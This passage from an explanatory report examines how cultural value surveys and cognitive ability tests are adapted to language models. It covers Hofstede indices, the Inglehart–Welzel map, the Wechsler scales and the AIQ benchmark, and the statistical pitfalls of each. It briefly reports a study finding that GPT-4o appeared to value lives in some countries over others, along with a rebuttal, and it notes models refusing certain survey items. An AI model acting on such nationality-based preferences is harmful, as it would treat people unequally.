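Here m07 is a sample's average answer to question 7, and the other m terms are defined the same way. Question 7 asks how important it is to be consulted by one's boss, and question 2 asks how important it is to have a boss one can respect. Question 20 asks how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, and question 23 asks whether organisations should avoid giving anybody two bosses. C is a constant that the researcher chooses.

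Suppose the averages for questions 7, 2, 20 and 23 are 2.5, 2.0, 3.0 and 2.6. The index is then 35 × 0.5 + 25 × 0.4 + C = 27.5 + C. If the average for question 7 rises by one step, to 3.5, the index rises by 35 points. This is almost as large as the difference between the power distance scores of the United States (40) and India (77) listed in LibreTexts' *Hofstede's dimensions of culture theory*.

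A 35-point jump in the individualism index is unlikely in a national sample, because hundreds of people would have to change their answers in the same direction. It can easily happen with a model that gives nearly the same answer in every run. In Luther and Brown's study of eight models, Llama 3.1's index took only two values across seven prompts. It was 41.95 when the prompt assigned no nationality or an American, French or Japanese one, and 6.95 when the prompt assigned a Chinese, Indian or Iranian one. The two values are exactly 35 points apart, as they would be if one answer had changed by one step in all 50 runs.

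### What one model's score means

Hofstede's dimensions describe differences between countries. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* warns that the questionnaire is unsuitable for individuals and for studies of a single group. It is only for comparing samples that match in everything except culture, such as people with the same occupation in different countries. An individual's score mostly reflects that person rather than a culture.

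Hofstede explained in 2013 that new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries but not the published country scores. He was responding to two researchers who had surveyed 329 Arab students at one university and were surprised that the averages did not match those of Arab IBM employees from around 1970. Hofstede thought a match would have been more surprising, since students and IBM employees are different kinds of people. Comparing a model with the published American scores has the same problem, because a model is not a matched sample.

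The constant C adds to the difficulty because it affects every comparison with published country scores, although it cancels out when a researcher compares groups within a study. Luther and Brown chose their constants so that the midpoint of the scores in each study was 50. A model's score therefore depends on which other models and prompts the study included.

GPT-4 scored 80.5 on long-term orientation in the study of eight models and 96.0 in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*. The constants caused most of this difference. Without them, the scores are 49 and 52, because the model's answers were almost identical in the two studies.

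These two studies are also, in effect, an unplanned retest, because both gave the same English questions to five of the same models and told them to answer as "an average person". Without the constants, 15 of the 30 indices (six per model) differ by less than 3 points between the studies. The largest difference is 22 points, for GPT-4.1's power distance. Most indices therefore repeat well with an identical prompt, at least when each is averaged over 20 or more runs.

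It is doubtful that the indices measure culture even when people answer the survey. Gerlach and Eriksson tested three of the 2013 scales on 22,863 people in 57 countries. The countries' scores correlated at only 0.17 to 0.28 with Hofstede's official ones, which come mainly from older questionnaires. Cronbach's alpha across countries was 0.31 for indulgence, 0.04 for individualism and −0.71 for power distance. Hofstede had responded to similar criticism of an earlier version by blaming poorly matched samples, but when Gerlach and Eriksson kept only female students aged 18 to 28, the highest alpha was still 0.37. Studies that compare a model's scores on the 2013 scales with the official country scores are therefore using two measures that correlate only weakly in people.

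Adapting the questions for models can also change their meaning. Luther and Brown changed "Are you a happy person?" to "Is the average person happy?" so that the models would answer. A model can answer the new question from general knowledge about people, whatever values it might have.

### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The Inglehart–Welzel map places countries on two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A country's position is calculated from ten survey measures: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, the acceptability of homosexuality, the acceptability of abortion, national pride, an index of post-materialism and an index of personal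 autonomy.

Nguyen and Ahmad rebuilt the map with data from 88 countries. They standardised the countries' average answers and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of questions on which the countries differ most. The first two combinations, PC1 and PC2, give the coordinates:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

Researchers can place a model on the map by applying the same calculation to its answers. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) were the first to do this, in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*. All five GPT models they tested landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

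The map needs no arbitrary constant for each study, but it also compares a single respondent with national averages. People in any country disagree about homosexuality, so the country's average lies between the ends of the scale. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, GPT-4o and three other models gave the most accepting answer, 10 out of 10, every time. A model that answers this way can land on a part of the map where there are no countries. Two small Qwen models scored so high on the secular axis that they fell outside the published plot.

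### How precise the coordinates are

Nguyen and Ahmad tested twelve models, using their noise-to-signal ratio to compare each model's own variation with the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 combinations of model and question they could evaluate, and above 2 for 14. The question about abortion was the least reliable, with a median ratio of 1.38, while the median for the autonomy index was 0.

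Large commercial models were not always steadier. GPT-4o exceeded the threshold on six of the ten questions, and GPT-4o-mini on only two. The two models are closely related and answered the same prompts, but their positions on the map, (3.66, 0.18) and (6.05, −1.72), are about three units apart.

The figures for hosted models are less certain than those for open ones because the hosted models offered limited or no control over seeds. Anthropic's interface has no seed setting, so Nguyen and Ahmad ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at deterministic settings and measured no seed noise on any question. This result follows from the settings and is not evidence that the model's answers are stable in ordinary use. The researchers treat the measured seed noise of the hosted models, and therefore their ratios, as lower bounds.

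For GPT-4o, however, there may be an error in the other direction. The paper gives the temperature for the rewording test as 0 in one passage and as the provider's default in another. If it was the default, the variation between wordings includes some random noise, so the ratio includes that noise twice.

Changing only the tone of the system prompt could shift a model's answers substantially. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote the prompt in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, always telling the model to answer as a human being. Mistral-7B moved by up to 2.41 units on the cultural map, which they describe as comparable to the distance between countries, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. On average, the friendly and combative prompts both shifted models towards self-expression and secular values, compared with the neutral prompt.

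Two models can't be placed on the map because placement requires answers to all ten questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused the one about national pride. These are among the questions on which cultures differ most, so safety training may remove answers that the map depends on.

Nguyen and Ahmad recommend excluding any question with a ratio above 1 before interpreting a model's culture. This would remove a median of four questions per model. The recommendation is easier to apply to single questions than to positions on the map, because the usual calculation would no longer work with the remaining answers and different models would lose different questions.

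### Reversed scales and other formats

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the answer scale, and separately asked the models to answer with an option's text instead of its number. Neither change should affect an opinion, but every model's answers changed significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114.

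A shift of 0.114 is about a third of a step on a four-point scale. The countries differ by so little because each country's figure is an average over many people. For a model's average to shift by the same amount, about one in three of its answers has to move one step in the same direction. That is a large effect for a change of format, although a single changed answer would not be surprising.

Khan and colleagues also used decisions to measure models' cultural values. They had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters into pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and had the models rate 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating had a very large effect on the preference between long-term and short-term letters (0.77) and almost none for power distance (0.015). Changing the number of scale points between four, five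 and six had effects of at most 0.09. Asking the model to answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach had effects of up to 0.37, but this is weaker evidence of instability because a manager and an applicant might reasonably prefer different letters.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether results on a few cultural dimensions can be extrapolated to the rest. They had the models answer Hofstede's survey as people from 65 countries and grouped the countries by their scores. Groups based on one or two dimensions hardly resembled the groups based on all six. A researcher who finds that a model looks American on individualism therefore can't assume that it looks American in general. The same was true of the human data, so this is a property of the dimensions and isn't specific to models.

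To test steering, Khan and colleagues asked the models to answer the 180 questions as people from each of the 15 countries. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human averages as the countries' averages were from one another. With an automatically optimised prompt containing examples, the ratio fell to 1.94, which suggests that the steering prompt matters a great deal. The researchers conclude that people from another country would be a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to imitate it. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, though, because individuals are also much further from their country's average than two national averages are from each other.

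### Prompt language

In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown gave six models Hofstede's questions in English and in simplified Chinese. They measured a model's distance from a country by adding up the differences between their scores on Hofstede's six indices. Asking in Chinese brought the models 15% closer to China in total. Asking in English but telling the models to answer as an average person from China brought them 30% closer.

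The totals hide large changes in opposite directions. GPT-4.1's power distance score rose from 11 in English to 93 in Chinese, while GPT-4's fell from 58 to 0. Of the six models, three scored higher on this index in Chinese and three scored lower. Language affects the answers, but its effect on one model doesn't predict its effect on another.

Differences in translation may cause some of this. The Chinese prompts in the study switch between the formal and informal words for "you" from one question to the next, which changes the tone. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took its Arabic and Chinese questions from Hofstede's website, which publishes researchers' translations "without quality control", according to Geert Hofstede BV's *VSM 2013*. A tester can check a translation by having a second translator put it back into English, and can estimate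 how much the translation affects the answers by testing two independent translations in the same language.

### Assigned nationality

Assigning different nationalities to one model is closer to the intended use of Hofstede's survey than testing a model on its own. The simulated groups differ only in nationality, and the constant cancels out when the researcher compares them. The table shows power distance for five nationalities in Luther and Brown's study of eight models, with the country scores from LibreTexts in the first row.

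| Respondents | United States | France | Japan | Iran | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 68 | 54 | 58 | 77 |
| GPT-4 | 52 | 26 | 49 | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 18 | 89 | 68 | 66 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 57 | 84 | 101 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 42 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47 | −2 | 67 | 42 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26 | 25 | 47 | 43 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 | 42 | 55 | 102 | 67 | 67 |
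| Mistral Large | 18 | 17 | 17 | 42 | 42 |

Seven of the eight models scored India above the United States, as in the human data. But six scored France below the United States (two of them by less than 2 points), although France scores 28 points higher in the human data. The models may be following a stereotype that Western countries are egalitarian and others hierarchical. The size of the differences is also unreliable. The gap between India and the United States is 37 points in the human data and 84 in GPT-5's answers.

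Across all six indices and six countries, assigning the nationality reduced the distance from the real scores for seven of the eight models and increased it for Llama 3.1. The clearest failure was France, where every model that answered as an average French person was closer to the American scores than to the French ones. These distances depend on the constants, unlike the order of the countries in the table.

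Masoud and colleagues avoided the constants by checking only whether models ranked the United States, China and the Arab countries in the right order on each index. The rank correlation, averaged over the indices, was 0.11 for GPT-4, −0.39 for GPT-3.5 and −0.73 for Llama 2. These averages are rough, because swapping two adjacent regions in a ranking of three changes the correlation by 0.67, and the models are now old. Masoud and colleagues' masculinity index differs from Luther and Brown's because it weights one pair of questions by 25 instead of 35.

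Results on the Inglehart–Welzel map are more favourable. Tao and colleagues found that assigning a nationality to GPT-4 and its two successors moved their answers closer to the country's real position for 71% to 81% of countries. However, a model that starts far from a country's position can move closer and still be in the wrong part of the map.

### Values after a conversation on another subject

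In practice, a model rarely answers a value question at the start of a conversation. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač and colleagues tested whether an unrelated conversation changes the values a model expresses. They used the Portrait Values Questionnaire, whose 40 items measure ten personal values, such as tradition, benevolence and power. The questionnaire was designed for individuals, so it avoids the main problem of applying Hofstede's indices to a single model.

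Each of 21 models first had a short exchange with a second copy of itself, which played a human user. The opening message set one of five topics: grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. The model then answered every item separately, with the exchange still in the conversation. In one version, the model played characters from Tolkien's books or well-known real people, and in another it had no persona.

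The rank order of the Tolkien characters was not very stable across topics. The rank-order correlation between pairs of topics was 0.43 for the best model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, and 0.15 to 0.20 for two versions of GPT-3.5. Longer conversations reduced the stability further.

Most models kept their own order of values more consistently without a persona. The ipsative correlation was 0.84 for Mixtral and 0.73 for Qwen-72B, but only 0.47 for the largest Llama 2 chat model. The correlations only compare conversations on different topics, so part of the change may be ordinary variation between any two conversations. Comparing conversations on the same topic would measure that variation. All the models date from early 2024 or before, and newer ones may keep to a role better.

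### Evidence for coherent values

Other researchers have found much more order in models' values. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reproduce the structure of human values. People who care a lot about power, for example, tend to care less about the welfare of others. The results depended on the prompt, but when a model was told to answer as a person who holds a particular value, its ranking of values and the correlations between them were close to people's.

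This fits with Libovický's finding that answers from separate conversations with four small models, without such instructions, did not show human patterns of correlation. A model can evidently learn from text which values go together and apply this when it plays a person who holds one of them, but its answers without a persona may still lack those patterns.

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. They compared answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open formats, and four languages. The models were relatively consistent across all of these, but less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

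Differences in topic may explain part of the disagreement with Nguyen and Ahmad. A broad set of topics includes many on which a model will give the same answer to nearly any wording, whereas the Inglehart–Welzel map relies on questions that divide people. Abortion was the least reliable of its ten questions. The two studies also measure consistency differently. Moore and colleagues measured how similar a model's answers are to one another, while the noise-to-signal ratio also depends on how much the models differ.

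*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that models' preferences are coherent. For example, a coherent model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The researchers made models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. The choices were coherent enough to fit a scale of how much the model values each outcome, and larger models' choices were more coherent. From the fitted scales, the researchers calculated that GPT-4o values lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan.

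Khan and colleagues suspected that the lack of a neutral answer had produced this ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, presenting each pair in both orders and repeating the test three times. On a four-point scale without a middle option, the model again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with the option "No preference", it chose that option in every comparison, so all the countries had the same score.

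The experiment is good evidence against describing GPT-4o as simply valuing some nationalities over others. It is weaker evidence against coherent preferences in general, because it covered one model and one kind of choice. "No preference" is also the answer that safety training would encourage, so it may hide a slight preference that affects the model's decisions when it has to choose. A better test would offer the neutral option while varying the number of lives, for example ten in one country against twelve in another. A model that values all lives equally should choose the twelve, whichever country they are in.

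### A robust lean with uncertain coordinates

Nguyen and Ahmad's data were noisy but showed the same Western lean that Tao and colleagues reported. With the neutral prompt, all ten models that they could place on the map were on the self-expression side. The models' average position was (2.97, 0.59), only 0.39 map units from the position of (3.35, 0.50) that Nguyen and Ahmad take from the earlier study.

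Such a lean can be robust even when individual positions are not, because it takes a larger error to move a model to the other side of the map than to change its position relative to another model. Suppose that two models both have a true horizontal position of 3, and that changes of wording shift the measured position with a standard deviation of 1. Each model will then appear on the survival side, below 0, only about once in 700 measurements. But the two measured positions will differ by more than one unit almost half the time, even though their true positions are the same. Averaging over ten models makes the estimate of the general lean more precise, but not the estimate of any one model's position.

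However, the models in these data share a lean only on the horizontal axis. On the vertical axis, six were on the secular side and four on the traditional side, with positions from −1.72 to 3.96. The ten models' positions therefore don't fully support the claim that models share the values of Protestant Europe, which is both self-expressive and secular.

Averaging also can't remove an error that all the models share. Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English and required a bare answer without reasoning. They suggest that the lean towards self-expression may come as much from this procedure as from the training data, since Chinese-made Qwen models showed it too. That argument is not very strong, because Chinese developers also train their models on a lot of English text. Tone is an unlikely cause, because the friendly and combative prompts moved the models even further towards self-expression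 on average.

Hofstede's questionnaire gives some independent support for a lean toward the United States. In Luther and Brown's study, five of the eight models were closer to the United States than to any of the other five countries when they had no assigned nationality. DeepSeek-V3 was 98 points from the American scores and 314 from the Chinese ones in that study, and 69 and 299 points from them in the DeepSeek study. The two sets of constants differ by only 26 points in total, which is far too little to reverse that result. However, GPT-4 was closer to China than to the United States in both studies.

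Claims about individual models need much more care. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B have the same horizontal position, and GPT-4o is 1.69 units higher on the secular axis. This gap is weak evidence that GPT-4o is more secular, because a change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units.

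## Cognitive ability tests

Most cognitive ability tests come from psychology, and researchers have to change them before a language model can take them.

### What adaptation changes

An IQ score compares a person with people of the same age who took the same test under the same conditions, so any change to the test weakens the comparison. On the Wechsler scales, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15.

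Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, turned eleven subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale into text or images. They left out Block Design, Coding and Cancellation, which require a person to use their hands, so they could not calculate a processing speed score, one of the four scores behind a full Wechsler IQ.

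The remaining subtests may not measure the same abilities in a model as they do in a person. In Digit Span, a person repeats digits from memory, but a model still has them in its prompt when it answers, so a perfect score shows that it can copy and reorder text. A model also has no age, so it isn't clear which age group to compare it with.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also gave their adapted tests to people. In one test, of spatial working memory, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. Models receive a list of all their earlier moves. When eleven people received the same kind of list, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1. Without it, most of their mistakes came from forgetting which boxes they had opened. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that,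 with the list, the test no longer requires players to hold information in memory but still measures whether they can update and use it. This is reasonable to measure, but norms for the original test don't apply to the adapted version.

Turning pictures into text can change the difficulty even more. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a person completes a three-by-three grid of patterns. Haznitrama and colleagues wrote a version with strings of letters, digits and symbols, and argued that it measures the same construct, because the ability to solve unfamiliar problems does not depend on the medium. But nine people solved only 43% of the multiple-choice text items, while people in an earlier study solved 81% of the picture items. The items and participants differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of the change in difficulty, but it is still far too large to judge text scores by picture norms.

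### Wechsler scores and a harder replacement

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave the Wechsler subtests to six models from 2024 and earlier, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. The models scored between 114 and 145 on verbal comprehension and between 139 and 150 on working memory, but only between 50 and 81 on perceptual reasoning. Five of the six had a scaled score of 1 on Matrix Reasoning, where the average person scores 10. GPT-4 Turbo scored 150 on working memory and 50 on perceptual reasoning, so averaging the two would give it the same score as an average person, 100, and badly misrepresent both abilities.

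These scores are now out of date, and many were at the top or bottom of the scale, where a test can't distinguish between models. The researchers therefore wrote the AIQ Benchmark, with 428 new items in nine subtests, and gave it to six Gemini models. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of them.

| Subtest | Items | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
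| Vocabulary | 184 | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Algebraic reasoning in text | 39 | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| Algebraic reasoning in images | 39 | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Recognising a series of digits | 18 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing digits | 18 | 39% | 89% | 100% |
| Sorting digits | 18 | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting digits and letters | 18 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Completing patterns | 45 | 29% | 62% | 80% |
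| Finding what is missing from a picture | 49 | 53% | 63% | 80% |

The two algebra subtests present the same kind of puzzle about balanced scales, once in words and once in pictures. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the models have an architectural bias towards language. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fit that conclusion, since it scored 21 points higher on the word version, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same on both. Because the gap closed so quickly, it is weak evidence of a fundamental limit.

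Scores also depend on the answer format. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored at the 9th percentile on the Wechsler Vocabulary subtest, in which test-takers explain words themselves. It scored 96% on the AIQ vocabulary subtest, which tends to use rare words but offers five definitions to choose from.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues do not report repeating either test, so we can't tell from their scores how much a model's result varies between runs.

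### A battery with three runs

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the matrices once and two other tests three times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The repeated tests were spatial working memory and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player has to discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. The table shows the average working memory score and its standard deviation across runs for five of the models.

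| Model | Text, 8 boxes | Text, 12 boxes | Image, 8 boxes | Image, 12 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 0.63 ± 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.79 ± 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.98 ± 0.03 | 0.41 ± 0.38 | 0.62 ± 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.87 ± 0.18 | 0.63 ± 0.41 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |
| GLM 4.6V | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.57 ± 0.35 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.03 ± 0.04 |

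Under the formula used in this table, the standard deviation of three scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.47. Claude Sonnet 4's standard deviation was close to that limit when the image showed eight boxes, but its score hardly varied on the easiest and hardest versions, where it got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. All five models appeared perfectly stable on the easy text version, so testing only that version would have missed this variation.

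The paper describes the runs as identical, but the program generated a new game each time. Some of the variation therefore comes from where the tokens happened to be, although the score reduces this effect by penalising only avoidable mistakes. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation.

The eleven people also played three times, and their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.738 between runs. Haznitrama and colleagues call this good, although it is just below the 0.75 threshold they cite. They counted each combination of person and game version as a separate unit, so differences in difficulty between versions raised the figure. They do not report an equivalent figure for the models.

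On the text matrices, changing the answer format changed how the models ranked. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 56% of the items when it chose from eight options and 38.5% when it had to write the answer, while GPT-5 solved 54% and 60.5%, respectively. On the picture matrices, the best model, Qwen3-VL-235B, solved 49% and GPT-5 solved 28%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

### Same score, same items, same answers

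A model can get the same total in two runs while solving different items. Suppose it scores 80% on a 50-item test both times, getting 10 items wrong in each run. If it misses the same 10 items in both runs, its results match on every item. If it misses 10 entirely different items the second time, 20 items change between right and wrong, and its results match on only 30 of 50, or 60%.

If the model misses d items in both runs, it gets 30 + d items right both times, so 30 + 2d items have the same score in both runs. The number of identical answers lies between 30 + d and 30 + 2d, because the model may give two different wrong answers to the same item.

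| Items wrong in both runs | Same total score | Same items right or wrong | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | Yes | 68% | 64% to 68% |
| 10 | Yes | 100% | 80% to 100% |

If every item were equally hard and the model erred at random, the two runs would share two mistakes on average. Real tests mix easy and hard items, so runs usually share more. A score of "80% in both runs" is consistent with all three rows of the table.

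The total score itself is also less precise than it looks. The standard error of an 80% score on 50 items is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 91%. This interval is for the model's accuracy on the whole pool of similar items, of which the test is a sample. The variation between runs of the same 50 items may be much smaller. If the model always solves the same 40, its score never changes. If it has an 80% chance on every item, its score varies with a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

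Small tests are therefore bad at ranking models. If one model solves 40 of 50 items and another solves 45 of the same 50, the difference can't be significant at the 5% level in an exact paired test, even if the second model solves every item the first did plus five more (p = 0.06). In the AIQ pattern subtest, Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 84% and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro 80%, a difference of two items. Only 16% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

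### Ceiling effects

When models' scores bunch at the top of a test, the test no longer shows which model is better. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tried to prevent this by using series of up to 1,600 digits, compared with a maximum of nine on the Wechsler scale, but Gemini 3.0 Flash still got everything right on all four of the digit and letter subtests. They expect the benchmark will need harder items to measure future models.

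A perfect score can also look more certain than it is. The paper gives a 95% interval of 100% to 100% for 18 correct answers out of 18, because its method resamples the observed answers, which were all correct. An exact binomial interval runs from about 81% to 100%. A model that fails one item in ten would get all 18 right about 15% of the time.

### Items that the model has seen

Freiesleben (2026) points out in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that test items should be new to whoever takes the test. Few people have read the Wechsler items in advance, but a model's training data may contain many published test items and their answers.

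The problem is common because 38.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reuse earlier benchmarks, human exams or other existing sources. Reused items can also be unrepresentative. Exams that forbid calculators, for instance, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that scores well on them may not do as well on problems with larger numbers.

Both 2026 studies wrote new items for many of their subtests, which prevents a model from recalling the exact answer. The model may still have practised thousands of items of the same type, which few human test-takers have done. A tester can check whether a model relies on a familiar item by altering the item slightly and seeing whether the model still succeeds.

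### Altered items: theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know or believe, and psychologists often test it with false-belief stories. In one, somebody finds a closed bag that is labelled "chocolate" but is full of popcorn. A child who understands false beliefs will say the person expects chocolate.

*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that the psychologist Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of such tasks, a result comparable to that of a nine-year-old. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports another of his results, based on forty tasks that a research assistant wrote by hand so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-olds do. The newer model thus matched children three years younger than the older model did, which suggests that such age comparisons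 depend heavily on the choice of tasks and the scoring.

In one test of reasoning about beliefs, a person finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must say what the person thinks is inside. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. The person can now see the popcorn, so the correct answer changes, but in Ullman's examples GPT-3.5 often answered as if the bag were still opaque. A model that repeated the usual ending of a familiar story would make this mistake. The examples show that the failure occurred, but not how common it was, because Ullman did not collect a random sample.

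### Altered items: analogies

In a letter-string analogy, the test-taker might see "abc" change to "abd" and have to change "ijk" in the same way, to "ijl". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) gave people and several GPT models problems of this kind with scrambled alphabets. If the alphabet begins m, t, a, r, k, and "mta" changes to "mtr", then "tar" changes to "tak". *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that people generally coped with the new alphabets, while the GPT models did worse than with the normal one. The models also struggled when the blank in a matrix of digits was not in its usual corner, but this made little difference to people.

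Including people strengthened the study by showing that the changes did not make the problems much harder for humans. But a change that is easy for people can still give a model extra work unrelated to analogy. To find the letter after r in a scrambled alphabet, the model has to keep track of positions in an unfamiliar list. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 reply in which models did better on scrambled alphabets when they could run code to help with such steps. Models therefore failed at least some of the problems for reasons other than missing the analogy.

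### Altered items: grade-school mathematics

GSM8K consists of 8,500 grade-school math word problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues created a test called GSM-Symbolic by taking 100 of these problems and changing the names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. They reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants, and took this as a sign that the models do not really reason.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test with 20 of the models, all open and now old. Only eight had a statistically significant change in accuracy. The 5,000 variants come from only 100 problems, and variants of the same problem are not independent. Treating them as independent is the same mistake as counting runs of one model as separate participants.

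The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, so some of the extra errors may have been arithmetic mistakes. After accounting for this, the effect was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was also not significant with any of four other prompt formats, two of which let the model write code instead of calculating.

The reanalysis does not prove that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, a model that scores 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so the test could easily miss a small decline. The consistent direction of the original results is also some evidence of a decline, though weaker than 25 independent results would be, because every model answered the same problems. It is fair to conclude that some older models did worse on the variants, for reasons that differed from model to model.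 Researchers still repeat the simpler claim that changing names and numbers significantly reduces performance. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), for example, cites the original study as having shown this.

### Newer models on unfamiliar items

These failures don't necessarily apply to current models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) concludes that models that reason before answering cope better with changes to theory of mind tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% of the newly written algebra puzzles in the AIQ Benchmark. GPT-5 solved 60.5% of the new text matrices when it had to write the answer, compared with 44% for people.

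These results make it unlikely that newer models succeed only by recalling specific items. They do not show how a model's answers change when a familiar item is altered, because neither benchmark pairs original items with altered versions. The best test would give such pairs to models and people, and keep the arithmetic and other side tasks equally hard in both versions.

### Whether one ability explains the scores

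People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a general factor, g, which is the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the largest share of the variance between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the typical share as 40% to 60%. Psychologists disagree about whether g is a real ability that causes the scores or only a summary of their correlations.

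If k tests all correlate at r with one another, the share of the largest component is

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

If every pair of tests correlates at r = 0.4, the first principal component explains 55% of the variance in a battery of four tests and 43% in a battery of twenty, so these shares are not directly comparable between batteries of different lengths.

Models show an even stronger general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. He cites Ilić and Gignac, who found about 66% for 591 models but preferred to call the factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it seemed to reflect learned knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

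A strong factor can appear without a single underlying ability, though. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so even unrelated skills will correlate across models, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages. Developers also train their models on similar text and try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks, which may also make scores correlate.

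To reduce the effect of time, Krakauer divided the models into four periods. The largest component's share was 92% in 2023 and early 2024 but 64% from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. He suggests that models were becoming more specialised. However, the last period contains only four models, and with so few, the largest component would average around 60% even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. Several of the benchmarks were also close to their ceiling by then, which leaves little variation to correlate. Krakauer says that the data are too few to confirm the change.

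*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and model size explained about 47% of the differences in that factor. When he included size in the analysis and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve, the dominant factor split into two large ones, which accounted for 41% and 36%.

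His own results suggest that the curve caused most of this change. A version with the curve but without model size produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%. Removing the effect of size also lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains part of the general factor, but these data do not show that the rest is an illusion. Some of it could come from the amount or quality of training data, which the number of parameters does not capture.

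### Whether tests relate to one another as they should

A general factor makes it harder to justify saying that a test measures a specific ability such as "mathematical reasoning". As with personality scales, the tests need convergent and discriminant validity. Kearns explains that if two mathematics tests correlate no more strongly with each other than with a history test, a high mathematics score may only mean that the model is good at benchmarks. In his data, two tasks about recalling attributes from lists correlated at 0.93, while a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at only 0.11.

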